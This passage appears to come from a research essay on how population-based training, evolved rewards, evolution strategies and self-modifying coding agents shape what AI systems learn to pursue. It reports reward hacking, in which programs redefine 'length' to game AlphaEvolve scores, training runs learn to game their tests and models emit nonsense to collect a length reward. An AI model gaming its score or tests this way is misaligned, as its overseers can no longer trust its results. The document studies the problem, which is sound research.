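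A different reward can help because agents have limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that well-designed internal rewards can make up for limited computing power. Suppose a designer wants an agent to reach a treasure at the end of a corridor, but the agent can plan only one step ahead. If only the treasure brings a reward, nothing guides the agent until it stands next to the treasure. Rewarding every step towards the treasure leads the agent there.

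The same reward would work badly for an agent that plans further ahead, because that agent could collect more reward by walking back and forth without reaching the treasure. The best reward therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as the designer's purpose. If an agent becomes more capable during training, a reward that suited it at the start may stop working.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term "optimal reward problem" for a designer's choice of which reward function to build into an agent. They note that earlier results showed that some rewards help limited agents. A designer still has to find them, and population-based training is one way to search.

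### Capture the Flag

In the fullest example, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Players score a capture by taking the opposing team's flag and carrying it to their own base while their own flag is there. They can also tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents trained in teams of two on randomly generated maps.

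The researchers wanted agents that win, but winning is a poor reward to learn from. It comes once per game, after 4,500 steps, and the agents discount later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step. A reward ten seconds away counts for 22% of its value. At the start of the game, the reward for winning counts for

$$0.99^{4500}\approx 2\times10^{-20}$$

of its value. Agents that received a reward only for the result learned nothing.

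Each agent therefore had an internal reward that depended on 13 events in the game. The table lists them with the points that Quake awards by default.

| Event | Default points | Sign of the agent's starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | 6 | Positive |
| Teammate captures the flag | 5 | Positive |
| Agent tags an opponent carrying the flag | 2 | Positive |
| Agent picks up the flag, returns it, or tags an opponent without it | 1 each | Positive |
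| Teammate picks up or returns the flag | 0 | Positive |
| Opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | 0 | Negative |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return the flag | 0 | Negative |

The agents started with random weights between 0.1 and 10 in size. Training then had two levels. If ρ is the event that agent p experiences at step t, w is the weight the agent gives it and γ is the discount factor, the two quantities to maximise are

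$$J_{\rm inner}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\,w_p(\rho_{p,t})\Bigr],\qquad J_{\rm outer}=\Pr(\text{agent }p\text{'s team wins}).$$

Both are averages over maps, teammates and opponents. Reinforcement learning raised the first by changing the agent's behaviour while the reward weights stayed fixed, and the population search raised the second by changing those weights and other settings.

#### Selection by winning

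The researchers estimated each agent's skill ψ with Elo ratings, a system from chess. They periodically picked a rival for each agent and estimated the chance that a team of two copies of agent i would beat two copies of agent j:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(\psi_i-\psi_j)/200}}.$$

Under the published rule, if an agent's estimated chance of winning was below 70%, the losing agent copied the better one's behaviour, reward weights and settings. This rule is ambiguous. Read literally, it made the weaker agent copy its rival every time, because the weaker agent's chance is always below 70%. If the researchers meant that the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, copying required a rating gap of about 74 points. The second version would preserve more variety, because agents of nearly equal skill would not copy each other.

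After copying, each reward weight had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. The agent then had to play 1,000 games before its settings could change again. Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 never changes its sign, so the search could shrink the penalty for being tagged by an opponent almost to zero but could not turn it into a positive reward.

#### What the evolved rewards added

In the researchers' tournament, teams of two finished agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two humans. To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers trained simpler versions. In one test, they put two copies of the same agent on a map without opponents, a task none of these agents had trained on, and counted the flags they scored.

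| Version | Rewards | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing against itself | Default points | 9 |
| Population | Default points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved weights | 23 |
| Population with a two-speed memory | Evolved weights | 37 |

The second and third versions differ only in their rewards, so comparing them shows the effect of the rewards most clearly. Replacing the default points with evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23 flags, though this test measures teamwork and navigation rather than winning against opponents.

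Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. The default points leave out seven of the 13 events, while the evolved rewards included weights for all 13 from the start, so some of the gain may have come from this extra information. A population with random but fixed weights for all 13 events would have tested this, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not include one.

#### How the weights changed

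The researchers plotted three of the 13 weights over training. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on and later shrank. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. Four increases of 20% are enough to double a weight, so random drift might also produce changes of this size.

The agents' behaviour also changed during training. They learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Halfway through training they often followed their teammates, then mostly stopped. Defending their own base became more common again near the end, when the penalty for captures by the opposing team had grown. This fits the idea that the evolved rewards shaped what the agents pursued, but the agents were also facing better opponents by then, which could have made defence more useful even without the larger penalty.

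Winning was not among the 13 events. An agent with a safe lead and ten seconds left would still have been rewarded for tagging an opponent, even though the tag could not change the result. The researchers report no test in which winning conflicted with the internal reward. Their experiments therefore show that the agents were good at winning, but not whether winning was their learned goal in the sense used here.

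### Whose success counts as fitness

Winning is a suitable objective in a competitive game, but in other settings an agent's interests can conflict with its group's. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) extended the work on optimal rewards from single agents to cooperating ones. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) used population-based training to study agents that have reasons not to cooperate.

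Fifty agents trained in two games about collecting apples, playing five at a time. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless someone leaves the field to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick them quickly end up with fewer overall. Agents could also tag one another, in which case the tagger lost 1 point and the target lost 50.

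Each agent received a reward from the game plus an internal reward u that depended on how all five players were doing:

$$r_i=r_i^{\rm game}+u_i,\qquad u_i=\mathbf v^{\mathsf T}\sigma(\mathbf W^{\mathsf T}\mathbf f_i+\mathbf b).$$

The vector f_i lists the recent rewards of the five players, starting with the agent's own. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. W, b and v are the parameters of a small "reward network". The search evolved these parameters while reinforcement learning trained the agents' behaviour.

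In one version, each agent had its own reward network, and its fitness was its own total score in the game. In the other, all five players in a game shared a reward network from a separate population. The shared network's fitness was the group's total score, while the fitness of each agent's behaviour was still that agent's own total. Some runs also grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been, instead of at random.

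| Reward network | Grouping of players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 apples in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | By cooperativeness | The same |
| Individual | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high in both games |
| Shared | Random | As high as individual networks with grouping by cooperativeness |

When agents were grouped at random and selected on individual fitness, an agent whose reward network led it to help others lost fitness while the others gained, so selection favoured selfish rewards. Scoring shared reward networks by the group's total fitness removed this disadvantage. The agents' abilities and the games were the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of whose success to count greatly affected what the agents came to pursue.

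The comparison does not show which part of that decision mattered most. The shared version gave all players the same reward, measured fitness over the group and evolved the rewards separately from the behaviour. Wang and colleagues did not test individual networks with group fitness, or shared networks with individual fitness.

#### Different games, different rewards

The best shared networks differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two numbers in v evolved to nearly zero, and Wang and colleagues think a simple preference for other players' success was enough. In Harvest, both numbers were large but had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents needed a more complex reward to keep one another from taking too many apples.

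The numbers in W, which set how much each player's success counted, evolved to arbitrary positive values. The researchers explain that co-players were random, so there was little pressure to give any of them a particular weight. This is underspecification of rewards, since chance set the values that made no difference to fitness.

The inputs to the reward network mattered too. In another version, the networks took as input the rewards that players expected in the near future instead of those they had recently received. Groups sharing these networks still did better than groups without reward networks, but their results were lower and less stable than those of groups whose shared networks used recent rewards. In Harvest, they also tagged one another more often and shared the apples less equally. The researchers think the expected rewards were unreliable until the agents had learned to predict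 them.

### What the developer sets and what the search sets

Population-based training can evolve rewards with a small population. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trained eight agents on a single machine to fight duels in the video game *Doom*. The agents received rewards for events such as killing an opponent or picking up a new weapon, and penalties for dying. The search adjusted the weights on these rewards and penalties, and an agent's fitness was the share of matches it won.

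Agents that trained against the game's scripted opponents soon won every match. Winning could no longer distinguish them, so the researchers used the number of kills as their fitness score instead. The best agent from the duelling population later played 100 matches against the best one from the population with scripted opponents, winning 78 and losing three. This result is little evidence about the effect of the evolved rewards, because the search changed reward weights in both populations. Petrenko and colleagues do not report the final weights.

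The three systems leave different decisions to the developer.

| | Capture the Flag | Cleanup and Harvest | Doom duels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30 | 50 | 8 |
| Fitness for rewards | Winning | Own total or group total | Winning |
| What rewards can depend on | 13 game events | Five players' recent or expected rewards | Game events |
| Random change to a reward weight | Up or down by 20% | Up or down by 0.1 | Up or down by a factor of 1.2 |

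In each case the developer chooses the fitness score and what the reward can depend on. The search could not have given the Capture the Flag agents a reward for sparing weaker opponents, because that was not on the list of events that could be rewarded. The developer also chooses how the reward weights can vary, and a small technical detail can make a large difference here. The Capture the Flag agents kept the signs of their initial weights because multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 cannot change its sign. In Cleanup and Harvest, the search added or subtracted 0.1, which can make a positive weight negative, so it could turn a reward for another player's success into a penalty.

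Within these limits, the search sets the relative size of the weights and when they change. A developer cannot always replace the search by training a new agent with the final values. Jaderberg and colleagues tried this in 2017 experiments on DeepMind Lab, with settings such as the learning rate. Agents trained from the start with the final values did worse than agents whose settings had changed during training. They did not test reward weights, but the Capture the Flag weights also changed a lot during training, so the same may hold for them.

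A fitness score can also fail to determine an agent's rewards, much as a training objective fails to determine its goal. Suppose one agent receives 1 point for picking up the flag and 6 for capturing it, while another receives 6 for picking it up and 1 for capturing it. Without discounting, both earn 7 points for each completed trip. If they always get home safely, they may play identically and win equally often, in which case selection favors neither. But against opponents who often tag them on the way home, the second agent can earn nearly as much by repeatedly picking up the flag as by bringing it home.

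An evolved reward therefore adds a step between the developer's purpose and the learned goal. The fitness score may not determine the reward, and the reward may not determine the goal, as when the CoinRun agents ran past the coin. One advantage of the extra step is that a developer can read 13 reward weights far more easily than the millions of weights in a network. If the search has given a large weight to something the developer dislikes, they can see this before testing the agent's behaviour and can fix or limit that weight.

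Developers have more control over the rewards if the search reliably finds the same ones. If populations with different seeds all arrived at similar weights, the developer's choice of fitness and events would explain most of the result. Chance would explain more of it if the weights differed but the agents won equally often. Jaderberg et al., Wang et al. and Petrenko et al. all report how well their agents performed, but none compares the reward weights that evolved in repeated populations.

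## Does searching with a population weaken the designer's objective?

In population-based training, weak agents copy strong ones. A copy inherits everything the stronger agent has learned, including traits that the fitness score doesn't measure. In population genetics, the mathematical study of how traits spread, a trait can spread through selection, because agents that have it score better and others copy them more often, or through drift, which is luck.

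### How selection moves a trait

Suppose the agents in a population differ in how cautious they are, and cautious agents score slightly better. Let σ be the standard deviation of caution and ρ its correlation with fitness. The selection intensity i is how far one round of copying raises average fitness, in standard deviations. If caution and fitness have a linear relationship and copies inherit caution in full, average caution changes in each round by

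$$\Delta = i\,\rho\,\sigma .$$

Replacing the worse half of a population with copies of the better half gives a selection intensity of about 0.8. If caution has a correlation of 0.1 with fitness and a standard deviation of 1, average caution shifts by 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 per round. One rule that Jaderberg and colleagues used in 2017 selects less strongly, because only the bottom fifth of agents copy from the top fifth. Its intensity is about 0.56, so the shift is 0.056. Ten rounds at that rate would move average caution by more than half a standard deviation, even though caution accounts for only 1% of the variation in fitness.

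The shift slows as copying makes the agents more alike, and it continues only if training or random changes create new differences. It is fair to assume that a new copy fully inherits the trait, although further training can change it.

### How drift settles what fitness ignores

Now suppose that 6 of 30 maze agents prefer lines and the other 24 prefer gems, and that this makes no difference to their scores. Copying still makes the population uniform. Whenever an agent is overwritten, its lineage may end, and no new lineage can start. Eventually all the agents descend from one original agent. If preference has no effect on copying, each of the 30 is equally likely to be that ancestor, so the preference for lines takes over with probability 6/30, or 20%. This assumes that copying and training don't change an agent's preference.

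To estimate how long this takes, suppose that in every round each agent becomes a copy of a random agent from the round before. Any two agents then have the same parent with probability 1/N, where N is the size of the population. With k family lines left there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could merge, so the average wait for the next merger is about 2N/k(k − 1) rounds. Adding up the waits gives

$$\sum_{k=2}^{N}\frac{2N}{k(k-1)}=2N\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr),$$

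which is 58 rounds for 30 agents. The sum ignores rounds in which several pairs merge at once, but these happen mostly at the start and take up little of the total. More than half of the time goes on waiting for the last two lines to merge. If only the bottom fifth copies in each round and the scores are pure luck, the same calculation gives roughly 100 rounds.

Many traits fall between these cases, with a slight effect on fitness. If others copy the owners of a trait more often by a fraction s, and the trait starts with a share p of the population, a standard approximation for its chance of taking over is

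$$\Pr(\text{takeover})\approx\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}} .$$

The table applies this to a trait that starts in a fifth of the agents.

| Effect on the chance of being copied | Takeover with 30 agents | Takeover with 300 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% lower | 16% | 0.6% |
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 1% higher | 25% | 70% |
| 5% higher | 47% | Over 99% |

A larger population selects more reliably for the fitness score, including differences so small that chance would swamp them in a small population. It does not reduce the role of chance in traits that the score misses. Whether this weakens the designer's objective depends on how well the score matches the designer's purpose. If a trait the designer wants lowers fitness by 1%, a population of 300 will almost always eliminate it.

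Searching with a population can greatly reduce variety. If 30 separate runs each have a 20% chance of producing a line seeker, at least one will do so 99.9% of the time. But a population that starts with 6 line seekers among 30 agents and then becomes uniform will end up with line seekers only 20% of the time.

### Reading the family trees

Each family tree in Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments ended with a single surviving line, but this is little evidence of strong selection because drift produces the same pattern. Their image-generation experiment trained 45 models for a million steps and allowed copying every 5,000 steps, or about 200 rounds. If scores had been pure luck and the bottom fifth had copied the top fifth each round, the models would all have shared a common ancestor after about 150 rounds on average. A single surviving line was therefore likely with or without selection.

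Jaderberg and colleagues interpret the long survival of several families as a sign that the search was exploring several promising solutions. Random drift would also produce this pattern, since the last two families usually coexist for much of the time it takes one family to take over.

Their Atari experiment may show more selection. Agents trained for 250 million steps, with 1 million to 10 million steps between copies, which allows 25 to 250 rounds of copying. In a population of 80, the largest they used, random copying would take about 265 rounds on average to leave every agent descended from a single ancestor. But the scores were noisy. Even late in training, some agents did much worse than the agents they had copied. Such noise lets a lucky agent pass on traits unrelated to skill.

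Final scores varied more across repeated runs with copying than without it on three of the four games. With 80 agents on Ms. Pac-Man, three runs with copying averaged 9,001 points with a spread of 711, while three runs without it averaged 6,506 with a spread of 354. Three runs per condition are too few to establish a difference, but the results are compatible with the idea that copying passes one agent's luck to the rest.

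### Searches that reward difference

Some population methods counteract this loss of variety by changing the objective itself. Novelty search drops the designer's goal from selection altogether. It scores an agent x by how much its behaviour b(x) differs from that of its k nearest neighbours among current and past agents:

$$\text{novelty}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}\bigl(b(x),b(x_j)\bigr).$$

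The designer still chooses how to describe behaviour and how to measure distance, and usually picks the solution to keep at the end. If b(x) is the place where a maze agent finishes, the search will produce agents that finish in many different places, but it does not directly select for whether they follow colour or shape to get there.

MAP-Elites keeps a performance score but limits which agents compete. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their range into cells. A new agent competes only with the agent already in its cell, and replaces it if it scores higher. If one feature were the share of test mazes in which an agent reaches the line before the gem, the search could keep both the best line seeker and the best gem seeker, whereas ordinary copying would tend to lose one of them. But the designer has to think of the feature in advance and be able to measure it.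 Differences between agents in the same cell that neither the score nor the features capture are still left to chance.

A league varies the opponents instead. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II, trained several kinds of agent against one another and against saved copies of earlier agents. Main agents had to do well against the whole league, while "exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. If agent i meets opponent j with probability q, it tries to maximise

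$$J_i=\sum_j q_i(j)\,\Pr(i\text{ beats }j).$$

All the agents may be trying to win, but different values of q give them different objectives. In an early version of the league, some agents also had additional objectives, such as building more of a particular unit. An exploiter can succeed with a single trick that works only on the main agents. It would make a poor final product, but it forces the main agents to learn a defence. The designer chooses which kinds of agent to train, which opponents they face and which agent to keep.

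### Averaging a population into one model

Evolution strategies use a population without letting any one member take over. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied them to all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion weights. In each round, they made 30 copies of the model and added random noise ε to the weights of each. They scored every copy and moved the original towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly:

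$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n ,\qquad Z_n=\frac{R_n-\bar R}{s_R}.$$

Here θ is the model's weights, α is the step size, and Z is how many standard deviations a copy's reward R is above or below the population average. The method then discards the copies and starts the next round from the updated model. It needs a score for each copy but no gradients.

It also changes the objective slightly. Instead of the reward F(θ) of a single model, the method improves the average reward of the models around it:

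$$F_\sigma(\theta)=\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\bigl[F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\bigr].$$

The designer sets σ, the size of the noise. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the noise makes the reward harder to exploit, because a model that finds a loophole usually has neighbours that miss it and score poorly.

Researchers used evolution strategies and GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, rewarding it only for matching the length of the shortest correct answer. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. It sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless there was a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without any such penalty, and the researchers saw no nonsense answers. The test covers one model and one simple reward,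 so it doesn't show that evolution strategies resist other loopholes.

#### Consistency across runs

Qiu and colleagues also repeated the conciseness test four times per setting. At each method's setting with the highest average reward, the standard deviation of the reward was 0.038 with GRPO and 0.008 with evolution strategies, a ratio of about five. They report a ratio of 15.5, which compares GRPO's least consistent setting with the most consistent setting of evolution strategies.

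Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found a similar difference. They trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn, with three seeds per method. The table gives accuracy on each task just after training on it.

| Task | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles | 74.5% ± 0.7 | 69.2% ± 4.9 |
| Mathematics | 71.7% ± 0.4 | 69.8% ± 5.9 |
| Chemistry | 74.9% ± 1.0 | 64.5% ± 7.3 |
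| Reading comprehension | 87.5% ± 0.6 | 89.8% ± 1.3 |

Part of GRPO's larger spread probably comes from the tests. Before training, the same model's mathematics score varied by 4.0 points across the GRPO runs but only 0.4 points across the others. The tests can't explain all of the difference, since starting chemistry scores varied by less than a point with either method.

The consistency did not extend to earlier tasks. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on the arithmetic puzzles had fallen to 64.9% ± 8.8 with evolution strategies and was 70.5% ± 3.8 with GRPO. Runs had scored similarly on the puzzles while the reward covered them, but their scores diverged once it no longer did.

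#### Drift in the weights

Hoy and colleagues explain such side effects as a kind of drift. In directions that matter to the reward, the noisy copies score differently and the average moves the model towards better weights. In other directions, the scores carry no information, so each update adds random noise. After T rounds, a model with d weights will have drifted by an expected squared distance of

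$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2=\frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N} .$$

With their settings (α = 0.00075, 100 rounds, 30 copies and about 4 billion weights), the formula predicts a distance of about 87. They measured 87.3, compared with 1.0 for GRPO, so nearly all the movement was what random drift would produce. A larger population would reduce the distance, but only slowly, because the distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, N.

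Despite the distance, blends of the two methods' final weights worked about as well as either model, so no region of poor performance lay between them. Most of the drift was harmless on the four training tasks. It may do more harm to other abilities, though researchers disagree about how much. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found substantial losses, while *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found few.

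| Comparison | Distance moved, relative to GRPO | Other abilities after evolution strategies | Other abilities after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdi and colleagues | About 1,000 times | About 10% below their best on one test | Stable |
| Hoy and colleagues | 87 to 107 times | General knowledge down 3.7 points, instruction-following up 2.2 | Up 0.8 and down 1.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues | 41 to 44 times | Average change of −0.5 to +1.5 points in three models | Average change of +0.7 to +2.3 points |

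Ba and colleagues attribute the losses in the first comparison to overfitting, since those models had only 200 training examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. But Abdi and colleagues found that the older ability kept declining after accuracy on the new task levelled off at around 200 rounds. Drift would cause this, because the weights keep moving even when the reward can barely improve.

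Ba and colleagues' results also support the idea that most of the weights' movement serves no purpose. They undid the smallest weight changes, up to about 90% of the total in some models, and performance on the target task stayed about the same. They also found that larger models need smaller populations. After 300 updates, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered reward by 0.035 for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 for one with 3 billion. A developer who therefore cuts the population would see little difference in reward, but using a quarter as many copies should double the distance the weights drift.

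These experiments tested accuracy and changes in output, not which goal a model pursues when goals conflict. If a preference depends on directions that don't affect the reward, drift could change it, and could do so differently across seeds. For each stage of training, Hoy and colleagues compared the change in a model's outputs on other tasks with the change on the task it was learning. The ratio of the first to the second was 0.53 ± 0.41 for evolution strategies and 0.23 ± 0.11 for GRPO, but with only three seeds, that difference could be due to chance.

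#### Which method reaches higher scores?

It is also unclear which method raises the designer's chosen score more. On Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat GRPO with all seven models. Abdi and colleagues used the same implementation of evolution strategies and found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks. Both groups tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, where GRPO reached 14.8% in Qiu and colleagues' experiments and 56.4% in Abdi and colleagues'. The gap suggests that a weak GRPO baseline accounted for much of the advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies.

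The answer also depends on how many attempts a model gets. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can reduce "solution coverage", the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. Ba and colleagues measured this after training on school mathematics. In 15 of 18 comparisons, GRPO left the model less likely than before to find a correct answer within 16 or 32 attempts. Evolution strategies usually improved single-attempt results less but kept more of the model's original variety. On a difficult science test, for example, evolution strategies raised Llama-3.2-3B's chance of success within 32 attempts from 90.4% to 95.5%, while GRPO lowered it to 88.4%.

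Evolution strategies can also let designers use objectives that are hard to express with gradients. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to reward a model based on the relationship between its answer to a question and its separate answer about whether it knows. Since each noisy copy is a complete model, the designer can observe it in several situations before giving it one score. In principle, the same approach could reward an agent for choosing consistently across mazes, so that selection would act on part of its preference.

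### Populations of agents that rewrite themselves

In some recent systems, the population consists of programs that are built around a language model and alter their own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive. That agent examined records of its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version then took a programming test. If it still worked and could still edit code, it joined the archive.

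The search changed only the instructions, tools and procedures around the language model, whose weights stayed fixed. The best agents raised the share of solved problems from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-modification or without the archive did worse.

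The archive protects variety better than copying does. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, though agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to be chosen. Because no agent overwrites another, a variant that doesn't affect the score can't disappear, but chance still affects whether the best agent at the end has it.

Zhang and colleagues chose the test, the rules for admission and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not change any of them. Later systems change or relax these rules. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of whole family lines. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that another system, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure for making modifications. Zhang and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite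 their own training scripts, but did not try this. Such a search could change the model's learned goals as well as the code around it.

#### Gaming the score

A search that selects strongly on a score also finds the score's loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that this is a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system in which a language model rewrites programs to improve their score. One user found that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. A reviewing agent checked users' scoring rules for common loopholes before each search and caught many, but programs that gamed the score still emerged regularly.

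Selection favors the programs that score highest, including any that exploit a loophole in the score. Adding more programs or more rounds would make the search more likely to find such a loophole, so the designer has to fix the problem by changing the score or inspecting the winning programs.

#### Repeating the search

A few researchers have repeated an entire evolutionary search to see how much the result depends on chance. *M⋆* (2026) evolved memory systems for language-model agents, running the search with five random seeds on each of three tests. The standard deviation across seeds was between 5.7% and 10% of the average score, and 14 of the 15 searches beat the best existing method.

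*RLDISCOVER* (2026) used language models to evolve reinforcement-learning algorithms, with three searches per condition. The full system averaged 0.784 over four tests, compared with 0.762 and 0.758 for two reduced versions. On one of those tests, however, the full system's results had a standard deviation of 0.095 across searches, several times the gap between the averages. A developer who ran each version once could easily pick the wrong one. Even two searches with equal scores may have produced programs that behave differently where the score does not apply.

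## How much of the learned goal do the designer's choices explain?

Repeated runs show that chance affects what a model learns. To compare the effect of chance with that of the developer's choices, we need several runs under each of several objectives. We can then divide the variation across all the runs into a part associated with the objective and a part that remains among runs with the same objective.

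### Dividing the variance

Let Y be 1 if a run learns the intended goal and 0 if it learns another. If runs learn the goal with probability p, the variance of Y is p(1 − p). The law of total variance splits it by objective O:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_O\bigl(\mathbb E[Y\mid O]\bigr)+\mathbb E_O\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid O)\bigr].$$

The total variance is the variance between objectives plus the average variance within one objective. The share that the choice of objective explains is the variance between objectives divided by the total variance.

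Suppose a developer uses objective A for half of its runs and objective B for the other half, and 90% of runs with A learn the goal but only 10% of runs with B do. Half of all runs then learn the goal, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each success rate is 0.4 from the average, so the variance between objectives is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within each objective is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The choice of objective therefore explains 0.16 / 0.25 = 64% of the total variance.

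That share may seem low for a choice that raises the chance of success from 10% to 90%, because it depends on the square of the difference between the two success rates. Success rates of 25% and 75% would give a share of only 25%, although most developers would care a great deal about such a difference.

The share also depends on which alternatives the developer compares. If B succeeded 70% of the time instead of 10%, the share would drop from 64% to about 6%, although A would work as well as before. If nine objectives in ten were like A and one was like the original B, the share would be 39%. Including a few absurd objectives raises the share and comparing only minor variants lowers it, so the most useful set contains the objectives a developer would seriously consider.

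In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a penalty to a small coding model's reward, and the number of training runs that learned to game their tests fell from seven of ten seeds to two of ten. The change of reward therefore explains about 25% of the variance in whether a run learned to game its tests.

#### Small samples and noisy tests

With only a few runs, an objective can appear to explain differences that are due to chance. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares an accuracy reward with a faithfulness reward, using three seeds for each. Scores for behavioural dependence were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the faithfulness reward. Applying the formula directly to these six scores attributes 21% of their variance to the reward.

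But two averages of three runs would differ even if the rewards had the same effect. If s² is the variance among the n runs under one reward, the squared gap expected from chance alone is

$$\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{n}.$$

Here that is about 0.0030, and the actual squared gap is 0.0031. Correcting for chance reduces the reward's share from 21% to about 1%.

The reward may still have affected how much the runs varied. The standard deviation was 0.091 under the accuracy reward and 0.024 under the faithfulness reward, though three runs per reward are too few to confirm the difference. A developer might value a reward that makes runs more alike, but the explained share would not reflect this benefit because it counts only differences between averages.

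Testing adds noise of its own. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares types of agent in a grid world, separates this noise from real differences between seeds. Its model treats an agent's score as the sum of several effects. Some seeds produce better agents, some maps are harder for everyone, some maps suit one seed more than another, and the same agent can get different results on the same map. If every agent takes the same n_m maps, n_r times each, the variance between the agents' average scores is

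$$V=\sigma^2_{\rm seed}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\rm seed\times map}}{n_m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\rm noise}}{n_m\,n_r}.$$

Testing on more maps shrinks the last two terms but not the real differences between seeds. For example, if identical agents choose a line or a gem with equal probability in each maze, their measured preferences after 100 mazes each will still differ, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

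### Agreeing on the wrong goal

Runs can agree with one another and still pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did when they ran past the coin. Let g be an agent's measured preference, such as the share of mazes in which it reaches the line before the gem, and let g* be the preference that the developer wants. Then

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(g-g^*)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb E[g]-g^*\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}(g).$$

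The mean squared distance from the intended goal is the squared average error plus the variance across training runs. Suppose the developer wants agents that always go for the line. One training method produces agents that all reach the line first in 30% of mazes. The average error is 0.7 and the variance is zero, so the mean squared distance is 0.49. Another method produces agents that always choose the line in half of its runs and always choose the gem in the other half. The average error is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the mean squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50.

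By this measure the two methods are about equally bad, but the second produces the right agent half of the time. Testing determines whether a developer can find and keep those agents. Reducing the variance does not always help. If the second method made every agent indifferent between the line and the gem, the distance would fall to 0.25, but no agent would seek lines.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the same decomposition to ask whether language models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong objective or by behaving inconsistently. Without retraining the language models, they took at least 30 answers to each question from each one and calculated what fraction of its error came from variance. This fraction rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to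 make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

A model's consistent error in this sense may still be an accident of its seed. If μ_s is the average behaviour of the model from seed s, and x is what that model does on one occasion, the full decomposition has three parts:

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(x-g^*)^2\bigr]=\bigl(\mathbb E_s[\mu_s]-g^*\bigr)^2+\operatorname{Var}_s(\mu_s)+\mathbb E_s\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(x\mid s)\bigr].$$

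Hägele and colleagues measured inconsistent error for particular models. Their estimate of consistent error combines errors that the objective produces every time with errors peculiar to one training run, because a developer can't tell from one finished model whether other seeds would have gone wrong in the same way. Finding out requires retraining. A new seed might fix an error peculiar to one run, but not one that the objective produces every time.

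### Maze agents with different training histories

Brown and Young provide the most detailed evidence on how a developer's choices shape learned goals. They varied what their maze agents learned to reach, and in what order. A single ranking could predict the agents' preferences.

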